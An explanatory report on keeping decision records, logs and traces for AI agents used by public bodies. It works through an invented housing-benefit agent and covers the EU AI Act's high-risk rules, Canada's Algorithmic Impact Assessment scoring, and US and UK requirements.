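# Decision Records and Trace Retention for Automated Systems in Public Procurement

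## What a decision record contains and who holds it

Public bodies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who may enter a country and which company wins a contract. A decision record is the stored information that lets someone later work out how one of those decisions came about. When a caseworker did everything by hand, the record was more or less the paper file. When software is involved, some of the information is in server logs, some is in a supplier's configuration settings, and some is held by companies that the public body has never dealt with.

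A public body may buy an automated system to use on the public, as a city does when it buys software to assess benefit claims. It may also use one in its own purchasing, to screen suppliers or score their bids. In that case, the person with a grievance is a losing bidder, and the official file is the tender file.

In an invented example, a city has bought an agent, the benefits agent, to process claims for housing benefit. An agent here is software built on a language model that chooses its own next steps and calls tools, data sources or other agents to finish a task. The benefits agent handles 20,000 claims a year and takes 40 steps on each, or 800,000 steps a year. The 40 steps are made up as follows: 12 calls to the language model, 18 calls to tools such as an income lookup or a rent calculator, 8 document retrievals and 2 hand-offs to other agents. The agent then recommends approval or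 refusal, and an officer signs each decision.

### Decision provenance

Scientists keep records of data provenance, which show where data came from, what processed it and where it went, so that others can repeat an analysis. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed using the same methods to hold organisations to account. The three argued from the premise that one system rarely produces an outcome alone. Data flows between components, often across company boundaries, and in most cases nobody can follow it past the boundary. For example, a faulty sensor may feed a bad reading to a model whose output triggers another component, causing damage far from the sensor.

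Their remedy is to record the whole "decision pipeline", meaning the chain of inputs to a decision, the decision itself, and its effects. For each piece of data, the record would identify the component that handled it and the legal entity behind that component. A later account, *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021), lists other context worth keeping, such as system configurations, business processes and workflow state. For a housing claim, the record would show which register supplied the rent figure and on what day, which version of the calculator used it, and which officer read the result.

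With such a record, an investigator can trace one refused claim back to an out-of-date rent table, then find every other claim the table affected. Even a good explanation of the one refusal would not identify the other claims.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a language model's account of its own reasoning can be plausible and still have no necessary connection with the truth, so a reviewer cannot rely on asking the agent why it recommended refusal. There is also a legal argument for examining the process. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start from English administrative law, where a court reviewing a public decision mostly examines how the body reached it rather than its merits. The court considers, for example, whether the decision-maker took account of everything relevant and nothing irrelevant,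 and whether it handed the whole decision to someone else. A reviewer can often answer such questions from the choice of data, the inputs and the outputs, without understanding how the model works. This approach seems right for most benefit disputes, but it will not help where the law requires reasons and nobody wrote any down.

Decision provenance was a proposal in 2018, and its authors were frank about what they had not solved. They left open how long to keep the records and how to join up records that different organisations hold. They also raised a problem of trust. The records bear on who is liable, so a company that keeps them may be keeping the evidence against itself. (It may equally be keeping the evidence that clears it, which is some incentive to do the job properly.)

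### Four kinds of record

"The records" can mean at least four things, so a buyer who asks for one kind may well receive another. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) makes the most useful distinction, between records *about* a system and records *from* it.

Documentation is about the system. It includes the tender documents and contract, the impact assessment, descriptions of the model and its training data, test results and staff manuals. Most of it describes what should happen. Cobbe and colleagues argue that it cannot replace records of use, because what people and systems do day to day tends to drift from the written procedure.

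A log is a time-stamped list of events that the software writes automatically as it runs. The benefits agent would process about 80 claims on an ordinary working day, so even at one line per step, its log would grow by some 3,200 lines, with entries from different claims mixed together.

A trace also comes from the system, but it covers one run and shows which step started which. The trace for a single claim would have 40 entries, showing for example that one model call led to an income lookup, whose result went into the next model call. An engineer can assemble traces from a log only if every line has a shared identifier, however long the log is.

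The case file is the official file on a person's claim, and such files long predate automated systems. It holds the application, the payslips, the letters in both directions, the decision notice and the officer's signature. The agent's 40 steps may appear in it as a single line containing the recommendation. The officer's reasons also belong in the case file, because software cannot observe them. Singh and colleagues note that what an employee thought or intended has to come from the employee, so if the officer does not record those reasons in the file, no other record will contain them.

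Suppose a claimant appeals on the grounds that the agent ignored a letter from her landlord. She needs the trace, which shows whether the run on her claim fetched the letter and passed it to the step that assessed her rent. The case file shows only whether the letter arrived in time. The documentation states that the agent is meant to read every attachment, and the log shows that the retrieval service was running that morning, but neither shows whether the agent used her letter.

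### What changes with an agent

The city gives a scoring model a fixed set of facts about a claimant and gets back a single number. If the city stores the facts, the model version and the number, it can run the calculation again next year and get the same result.

Reed and colleagues name three features that set agents apart. The user sets the goal, but the agent picks the means and may change them as information comes in. It can use tools and recruit other AI systems. It can also act directly, for instance by making a payment. The benefits agent has the first two features but only a little of the third, because an officer signs. The first feature alone means that a record as simple as the scoring model's is not enough. The agent may take different routes on two claims with the same facts, or on the same claim run twice, because language models usually generate text with some randomness.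 Only a record made at the time can establish which route the agent took.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes an agent's decision as a graph of delegated sub-decisions, each with its own inputs and outputs, with the evidence scattered across separate logs. It also scores four designs on how many of six kinds of evidence each produces without extra recording. A rule engine produces five, a mixture of rules and a learned model three, a learned model with a human reviewer one, and a system of several agents none. These scores are one researcher's judgements about types of system, not measurements. The zero is a harsh score because it counts only what a system produces by default and leaves aside tightly constrained agents that delegate in a fixed pattern. If evidence that extra logging could recover earns half a mark, the agents rise to 0.17 on a scale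 from 0 to 1 and the learned model with a human reviewer to 0.58, so better logging reduces the problem for agents but does not solve it.

The benefits agent's 40-step run is unusually long by the figures in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025), which surveyed people who build agents. Among the 60 deployed systems with an answer on step counts, 68% ran at most ten steps before a human intervened. However, builders may not count every retrieval as a step, and the paper warns against treating its 2025 figures as fixed rates. Its interviews also found systems more like the benefits agent. Some pipelines had more than 20 subtasks, and one agent prepared requests for insurance approval by looking up coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order.

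In 16 of the 20 systems that Pan and colleagues studied in depth, developers set the sequence of tasks in advance, so a task missing from the trace is clearly a fault. If the agent chooses its own sequence, a missing income check could be a fault or a sensible decision to skip an unnecessary step, and the reader cannot tell which unless the trace also contains the agent's plan.

Reed and colleagues observe that when an AI system only analyses and presents information, a human in theory makes the final decision, but in practice there is a clear risk that people stop exercising judgement and rubber-stamp. An officer's signature proves only that she signed, and Solozobov concedes that trace data alone cannot distinguish a real review from a ceremonial one. Timing helps a little, since an officer who signs eleven seconds after the recommendation appears has probably not read the payslips.

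### Who holds which record

Four parties stand behind the benefits agent. A model developer trained the language model, and a cloud host runs the servers. An integrator, the firm that won the city's contract, connected the model to the tools and to the city's databases. The city uses the result. (The EU's AI Act cuts the chain differently, placing its duties mainly on a "provider" and a "deployer".) Contracts vary, but without special terms the records would probably fall out like this:

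| Party | Records it holds | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and test documentation, version history, its own logs of the 12 model calls | The purpose of the calls and the outcome of the claim |
| Cloud host | Logs of servers, storage and access | The meaning of the data for any claim |
| Integrator | Instructions to the model, settings, tool versions, the trace of the run | The inside of the model, the officer's reasons |
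| City | Contract, impact assessment, case file, signature | The trace, unless the integrator hands it over |

Real chains are longer. The two hand-offs may go to agents that other companies run, and the integrator's trace may stop there. The city cannot look up its chain either. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They acknowledge that public documents omit private deals, so the map would probably miss a subcontract for rent data.

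Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a party can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but may know nothing beyond that. They add that the chain can change from one run to the next, because the output of one component may determine where the data goes afterwards. The city therefore needs the trace to find out who handled a claim, since the contract's list of subcontractors shows only who might have.

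A city's limited bargaining power makes this worse, since it is one of very many customers and large AI providers tend to offer standard terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Solozobov makes the related technical point that whoever runs an agent cannot compel a commercial model service to disclose its reasoning or the checks it applied. Of the 20 systems that Pan and colleagues examined, 17 used closed models. For 12 of the benefits agent's 40 steps, therefore, the best record the city can realistically get is the input text, the output text, the model version and the time of the call. Running an open model on its own servers would let the city keep those logs itself, but would not provide a reliable account of the model's reasoning.

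When a third party owns the system, a claimant may be unable to learn how their claim was decided. In their paper on reviewability, Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected intellectual property.

### What the records are for

An appeal concerns one claim, so the claimant and the tribunal need that claim's case file and, if the dispute is about what the agent read or overlooked, the trace. City managers and regulators who oversee the system look for patterns, such as how refusals differ between districts or how often officers depart from the recommendation. They need logs and outcomes in bulk, because a single trace reveals little about patterns. An auditor checks the commitments in the system's documentation against its logs and traces, and so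 needs all three.

Investigating an incident demands the most of the chain. Suppose the model developer updates its model and refusals of housing benefit claims start to rise the following week. To list the affected claims, the investigator needs the exact model version used for every call since the update. If the integrator did not store this information, only the developer has it, and the developer does not know which calls concerned housing benefit.

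In the reviewability paper, Cobbe and colleagues argue against keeping everything. Storage is expensive, a full record of decisions about vulnerable people is itself a privacy risk, and too much material may hinder a reviewer as much as too little. They would keep information that is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and intelligible to whoever will need the account.

Recording also changes how people work. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence of employees resisting the record-keeping that accountability rules had introduced. That could also happen at the city's benefits desk. Agreeing with the agent is less work for the officer if she has to type a reason only when she overrules it.

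## Working out which record duties apply to a purchase

A city that buys an agent for housing benefit will not find its record-keeping duties in one law. Some depend on how the law classifies the system, some on whether the city counts as its maker or only its user, and some apply to any public file. A buyer can sort them out by answering four questions in order:

1. What does the system decide, and about whom?
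2. Which rules bind the body that will use it?
3. In what role does the buyer act?
4. From what date do the duties apply?

The purchase file should include the four dated answers, because a later change to the system can alter any of them.

The answer to the first question should name the decision and leave out the technology, because the scope tests mostly depend on how the output affects people. For the benefits agent, the answer would be "It recommends whether a person should receive housing benefit, and an officer decides." A supplier might prefer "an AI assistant for the housing team", which may be true but doesn't describe that effect.

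### Rules outside the EU

In the United States, the main federal test is in memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025. It classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, or has legal or binding force over them. It also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on federal benefits and access to public housing. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place for such systems or stop using them. The memorandum would cover a federal agency running the benefits agent. It binds only federal agencies, so a city running the same agent would have to look to state law and to the conditions attached to any federal housing money it spends.

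Canada sets a lower threshold. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The output need not be the principal basis for the decision, and the technology need not be AI, so a rule-based calculator can qualify. The directive applies to systems in production that federal departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020 and, like the OMB memorandum, does not bind cities.

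The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, but its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The government only encourages councils, which run housing benefit, to do the same. Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government binds Commonwealth bodies but not states or cities. From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require the organisations it covers to explain in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information in making significant decisions.

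### The EU's high-risk test

The EU's AI Act applies to cities as well as national bodies and companies. Software counts as an AI system under the Act only if it infers how to produce its outputs, so a spreadsheet with a fixed rent formula is not covered. The Act's main record duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Whoever makes one must build it to log events automatically, and whoever uses it must keep the logs they control.

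One way a system can count as high-risk is through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and public benefits. The fullest guidance on it is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). The draft may change, and even a final version will not bind the courts. For public benefits, the list covers AI that evaluates whether a person is eligible, or that grants, reduces, revokes or reclaims the benefit. The Commission names housing benefits as an example but leaves out tax remission, which is not a benefit as such. The entry also covers firms that act on a public authority's behalf, so a city cannot avoid it by outsourcing the work.

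Annex III has no entry for public procurement, and the European Commission treats AI that assesses only companies as outside the entries that refer to natural persons. A tool that scores corporate bidders will therefore usually not be high-risk, but it may still have to meet the record rules for tenders.

The other way is through product law. AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, as lifts and many medical devices do. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not qualify.

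The same amendment moved machinery, such as a sorting robot at a recycling plant, largely out of the AI Act and into the EU's machinery rules. Those rules must adopt the AI Act's requirements for makers, including those on logs, but the list of articles to carry over does not include the one that requires users to keep logs. A city could therefore own a robot that produces logs but have no duty under either set of rules to keep them.

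### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk label if its provider shows that it meets one of four conditions. The system must do no more than:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
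- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A tool that sorts documents into fixed folders can qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" is already making a judgement. General legal references count as preparation, whereas a recommendation on a particular case does not. The draft's examples from benefits and health services show where the line falls:

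| Tool | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags applications that show signs of fraud, for a human to investigate | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's application | High-risk |
| Translates applications from a foreign language | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports that the case handler must still review | Exempt |
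| Works out which office should assess an application | Outside Annex III |

The third row may surprise suppliers of legal chatbots. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Profiling there means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. A system that predicts which claimants have undeclared income is almost certainly profiling them, but one that sorts them by age may not be.

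The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies. If it does, the high-risk duties, including logging, no longer apply to the provider or the buyer. The provider must still write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database. Cooley, another law firm, notes that the Commission had proposed dropping the registration, but the Parliament and Council kept it in a simpler form. A buyer should therefore look the product up before signing. The database entry will not contain the full assessment, which only the authorities can demand under the Act, so a buyer that wants a copy should ask for it during the tender.

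### Why an officer's signature does not help

Because an officer signs each decision, it is tempting to conclude that the benefits agent merely advises and the high-risk rules do not apply.

A system can be high-risk even when a human is involved, because classification depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission points out that adding a human does not change that purpose. The Act also requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so its presence can hardly prove that a system is not one. The first row of the table describes a case very close to the benefits agent. Human involvement matters only as evidence about the task, for example where an officer sits in on a conversation and can check the software's summary of it.

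The mistake probably comes from data protection law, where human involvement can matter because the GDPR restricts significant decisions based *solely* on automated processing. But even under the GDPR, a human signature may not be enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. An officer who approves whatever the agent recommends may be in much the same position as those lenders.

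In North America, record duties can also apply when an official signs the decision. The Canadian directive expressly covers technology that assists an official. Under the OMB memorandum, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, although the memorandum's phrase "a principal basis" leaves an agency some room to argue that its officers rely mainly on other things. Records of how often officers depart from the system's recommendation would test that argument.

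### Classifying the parts and missing the whole

The city could also make the mistake of classifying the benefits agent's 40 steps separately and never classifying the agent as a whole. The firm behind the document search says that searching is preparatory, and the firm behind the income lookup says that fetching a figure is a narrow procedural task. The model developer says that it sells a general-purpose model with no particular use in mind. Suppose one of the two hand-offs goes to a translation agent, whose maker can point to the translation example in the draft guidelines. Each answer is defensible, but together they leave the city with a set of exemptions and no classification of the agent that recommends refusing people's rent money.

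The European Commission, which mentions agentic systems by name, would treat the combination as a single AI system if its joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. An exemption that would apply to one part on its own then does not cover the whole system. For example, a translation tool may be exempt when an officer opens it in a separate window, but the translation is part of a high-risk system when the benefits agent calls the same tool and uses the result in its assessment.

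The draft is not entirely consistent about whether a component of a larger system can keep its exemption. Under one passage, a procedural function remains eligible if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that influence the case. Under another, a system loses the exemption if it is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whether or not it is separable. A component that only renames files could then lose its exemption when it is added to an agent. The first approach seems more sensible, but a component supplier would be right to ask for clarification.

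Classifying agents by purpose works better than classifying them by component would, because the provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market. At that point the system's purpose is known, but the services the agent will call on a given claim may not be. A buyer should therefore ask one company, normally the integrator, for one classification covering everything between the claim form and the recommendation.

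### When the buyer becomes the provider

The Act puts most of its duties on the provider. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, and it has fewer duties. If the integrator sells the benefits agent as its own product and the city uses it as sold, the integrator is the provider and the city is the deployer.

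The model developer has separate duties for its model but is not responsible for the finished agent. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined a comparable case with a bank's software and compliance teams, in which a recruitment system used another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The firm that built the whole system was responsible for compliance, but it might struggle to get the technical information it needed from the model's developer.

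A city can become the provider of a system it buys without realising it. The European Commission lists three ways a buyer may take on this role. It may put its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can then leave the duties with the supplier. It may make a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Or it may change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

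The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. If the city bought a general office assistant for drafting letters, and the housing team starts giving it claims and asking who is eligible, the city may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have a provider's duties for logging and documentation, even though no engineer has changed the software.

A lot then depends on how the supplier presented the product. The European Commission says that if a supplier offers a system for general use without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include them. In that case, the supplier was the provider of a high-risk system from the start. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service does not help the supplier if its sales examples encourage them. The city should keep the brochure and the demonstration slides, since who owed the duties may depend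 on them.

When the role shifts, the original provider must generally give the new one information and technical access. It does not have this duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The housing team's employer would then have a provider's duties but no right to assistance. Under the European Union's amending regulation, an original provider can be fined for failing to help, and a component supplier can be fined for failing to agree written terms with the provider.

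A city that commissions a bespoke agent and launches it under the city's name risks being the provider from the first day, because the city has "had it developed", in the wording of the definition of a provider. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibilities move along the supply chain. Until they are published, a contract for custom software should state who the parties believe the provider to be and why.

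### Dates, and systems already in use

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than first planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned. The European Union's amending regulation attributes both postponements to delays in the technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Cooley lists duties that kept their original dates, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot, which has applied since 2 August 2026. This duty would apply to the benefits agent if claimants could talk to it.

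If an Annex III system is on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly.

Law firms describe that deadline differently. Cooley presents 2030 as an extended date for public-authority systems in general, while Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) mentions it alongside the rule for systems already on the market. The date probably belongs to that rule, because it appears in the second sentence of the paragraph on existing systems, and the recital on that paragraph describes a grace period for systems already sold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which sets the old and new wording together, shows that the date is not new. If every public system had until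 2030, the 2027 date would have almost no effect on public benefits, where nearly all the users are public authorities. A city that launches a new kind of agent in January 2028 should assume that the duties apply immediately.

The grace period applies to a type and model of system and runs from the day its provider first put a unit on the EU market or into service, regardless of the date of the city's own contract. A city could buy the benefits agent in 2029 and still qualify if another city had bought the same product in 2026 and the design had not changed since. The buyer needs evidence from the supplier of both the earlier sale and the unchanged design.

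For agents, the second is much harder to prove. The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses how often AI systems change, and the EU's AI Office is still working on guidelines about substantial modification. A recital to the original Act treats a "significant change" in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But that test partly depends on what the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment, and a system sold before the rules applied may never have had one. Replacing the language model behind the agent is hard to call trivial if the new model changes which claims the agent recommends refusing. A sensible precaution is to save a full description of the system as it stands on 2 December 2027, including model versions, tools and instructions, so that later versions can be compared with it.

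### Duties that apply whatever the classification

A public body whose system falls outside all these tests still has to keep records. Public records laws generally cover information that an official body creates or receives in its work, whatever the format, so they can cover an agent's trace as well as a letter.

The GDPR applies because the claims contain personal data. The city must keep a record of how it processes that data and be able to show that it complies. Claimants can ask for a copy of the data about them.

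Freedom of information law can also cover records on a supplier's servers. The UK's Freedom of Information Act, for example, treats information that someone else holds on a public authority's behalf as the authority's own. Whether the integrator holds the trace on the city's behalf or for its own purposes depends largely on the contract.

A tool that needs no log under the AI Act, such as a standalone translation tool, can still produce records that belong in the case file. If it mistranslates a landlord's letter and the officer relies on the result, the translation belongs in the file, and the claimant can ask to see it.

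## Recording the case for automation before buying

A city that is considering the benefits agent should write down why it wants one while it can still decide not to buy. Governments usually do this in an impact assessment, a structured record of what a system will decide, whom it may harm and what safeguards apply, completed before the system is used. They adopted these assessments mainly to manage risk, but the records also help tribunals and auditors years later, because they can't easily judge whether a system has gone wrong without knowing what its owner expected of it.

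Canada's version is the easiest to examine because the government publishes the questions, the scoring rule and the results. Its open licence lets anyone reuse it, so the city could fill it in voluntarily.

### What the Canadian questionnaire covers

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again just before the system goes into production, then publishes the second version.

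The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the full wording, which differs between the design and implementation stages. At design, the department states whether the audit trail *will* capture every recommendation, and at implementation, whether it *does*. A buyer should keep both versions, because comparing them shows whether the department did what it said it would.

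The department records the case for automation first. It names the person who filled in the form and the senior official responsible for the programme. It gives its reasons for automating, such as a backlog or high costs, and its current performance against its service standards. It also has to state how it expects the system to change that performance, whether it considered a process without automation, and what would happen if it did not deploy the system. The city might write that a housing claim now takes 30 days and that it expects the agent to cut this to 10. If claims still take 28 days two years later, the city will find it hard to argue that faster processing was not its goal.

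The remaining risk questions cover the software, the decision, its effects on people and the data. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. Seven of the procedural fairness questions are directly about the audit trail. For example, the department must state whether the trail identifies the exact version of the system behind each decision, the authorised decision-maker and all key decision points. Another question is whether the system bases its recommendation on all the information the client provided. The city's answer to that question would matter to the claimant whose landlord's letter went missing.

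### Scoring the benefits agent

The answers produce a raw impact score, which measures risk and has a maximum of 169, and a mitigation score, which has a maximum of 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more), the tool deducts 15% from its raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels applies.

The government's guide to the tool gives the maximum score for each area but not the points for each answer, so the benefits agent's scores below are assumptions.

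| Risk area | Maximum | Assumed score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 | Public scrutiny, disadvantaged claimants, risk of fraud |
| System | 17 | 9 | An outside firm built and configured it |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 | Trade secret, hard to explain, variable output |
| Decision | 8 | 1 | One category applies, social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 32 | Uses judgement, covers every claimant, and a wrong refusal can lead to eviction |
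| Data | 55 | 30 | Personal data from several sources, letters in free text |
| Total | 169 | 95 | |

(The single point for the decision looks odd for a system that affects people's rent. That area has one question with eight boxes to tick and a maximum of eight, so each box is probably worth one point, however serious the decision. The seriousness has to show up under "impact".)

A raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which is Level III, or high impact. If the city earns 62 mitigation points for consulting widely and promising a good audit trail, the deduction lowers the score to 80.75, or 48%, and the agent drops to Level II, or moderate impact.

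Then the integrator admits that it can't tell which model version handled each claim, so the city changes one answer from yes to no. If that lowers the mitigation score by one point, to 61 (79%), the agent loses the whole deduction and returns to Level III.

Rewarding good records has some logic, because they make mistakes easier to find and correct. But logging the version number does not make a wrongly refused claimant less likely to lose her home, and a sharp threshold at the 62nd point encourages people to seek points just to reach it. The damage is limited, since a project with a raw score much above 100 stays at Level III regardless of what it promises.

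The Government of Canada tells departments that do not know an answer to select the option with the lowest score. Buyers who copy others should be more concerned than they are about this treatment of missing information.

Giving no points for an unknown answer is cautious on a mitigation question, but on a risk question it makes the system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. A city that buys an agent mainly because neighbouring cities have one may know very little about its training data or how the model works, and each gap would lower its risk score. Where the city doesn't know the answer, it should assume the worst plausible option and record that it has done so.

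### What each level triggers

The level determines the safeguards. The table follows the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
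| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as increasing transparency, strengthening accountability for senior officials, and improving testing and monitoring. A department should therefore check each cell against the current text.

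For the benefits agent, the 62nd mitigation point would remove the requirements for a human decision and for approval by the head of the department. But the city could not drop the officer's signature afterwards without a new assessment, because moving from partial to full automation changes how the system functions.

A real case came out at Level II, further below the upper limit. Canada's immigration department uses a model to assess whether foreign students are eligible to extend their study permits. According to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025), it had a raw score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69. On the current maximums, that is 34% before the deduction and 29% after it. The model is a decision tree, which a person can follow branch by branch. It can only find an applicant eligible, and all other cases go to an officer.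 The benefits agent can recommend refusal, and nobody can follow its reasoning on a diagram. These differences explain much of the gap between its score of 95 and the model's 58.

Scores from different years are harder to compare because they may come from different versions of the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that handles Employment Insurance work show a raw score of 30 and Level I under version 0.10.0, while the study permit assessment used version 1.0.1. Anyone who files a score should file the version number with it.

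### What the EU, the US and the UK require

The EU's counterpart is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act. Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT*, lists the deployers that must carry one out: public bodies, private firms that deliver public services, and users of AI for credit scoring and some insurance. Scott gives August 2026 as the starting date, but the postponement of the high-risk duties moved this one too. The assessment must contain:

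- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the kinds of people and groups that the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if those risks materialise, including its internal governance and its complaints procedure.

The AI Act's Article 27 assessment does not produce a score, and no result forbids the purchase. The list of what it must cover does not include the reasons for automating or the alternatives. The GDPR's data protection impact assessment, which the Article 27 assessment is meant to complement, comes closer to covering these because it includes whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.

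The deployer sends the results to a national regulator on a template that the EU's AI Office must supply. In July 2026, a list of Commission guidance from France's financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), marked several items as published, but not this template. The public sees only a summary, in the EU database.

The Act sets the deadline for the assessment at first use, which is late for a buyer. A city could sign a five-year contract, pay for the integration and only then assess whether anyone's rights are at risk. It would do better to draft the assessment before the tender and complete it with the winning bidder's information.

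In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to complete an assessment before they deploy high-impact AI. The assessment must set out the intended purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data and the model's suitability, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a plan for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. This produces a better record of the decision to buy than Article 27 does, because it includes a cost analysis and a named signature.

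An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing for a particular use if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report its waivers to OMB and publish a summary of them. Canadian departments can also request exceptions. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, these requests go to a government-wide review board after the official responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer approve them.

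The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a publication format, so a department can comply with it without having assessed very much. The first part of each record briefly explains to the public what the tool does and why the department uses it. The longer second part covers the responsible owner, the supplier, the tool's place in the decision, human review, appeals, the data and the risks. It also has a place for the department's impact assessments, where readers can learn that an assessment exists and sometimes find a link to it.

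### How many assessments exist

Canadian federal departments had published 22 algorithmic impact assessments by August 2024, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). The requirement applied to new systems from April 2020, so that is about five a year for the whole federal government. Departments have published more since, including Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026), which covers a tool that summarises veterans' claims.

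Whether 22 was a poor result depends on how many systems needed an assessment, and the Government of Canada seems not to have had a list. It published its first register of AI systems in November 2025. It calls the register an early version and says officials compiled it from existing sources, including the published assessments and answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests. Many of the roughly 400 systems listed have nothing to do with decisions about clients, so the difference between 400 and the number of assessments does not measure non-compliance. But if officials had to consult the government's own replies to information requests to find its AI systems, the government cannot have been checking each one for an assessment.

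Departments also decide for themselves whether a tool needs an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, which covers immigration, lists a completed assessment for a tool that assigns visitor visa applications to officers. That tool uses both advanced analytics and rules that officers wrote. A similar tool for applications made inside Canada uses only the officers' rules, and its assessment is listed as "Not required", with no reason that an outsider could check. That may be correct, for instance if the tool only distributes work, but the government's scope guide warns that even simple systems can be covered when their rules come from human experience and judgement.

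Published assessments can be incomplete without their scores showing it. Immigration News Canada reports that the immigration department was still completing the privacy impact assessment for its international student programme when it published the study permit results. Interim privacy notices were in place, but a reader who saw only the mitigation score of 69 out of 77 would probably assume that the privacy work was finished.

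In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records existed under the transparency standard in January 2025, about a year after the government made the standard mandatory for central departments. As in Canada, nobody could say how many there should have been.

### When a change to the agent needs a new assessment

An assessment describes a system as it was on one date. If the integrator rewords the benefits agent's instructions in March, adds a tool in April and replaces the language model in June, then by July the published assessment no longer describes the system in use.

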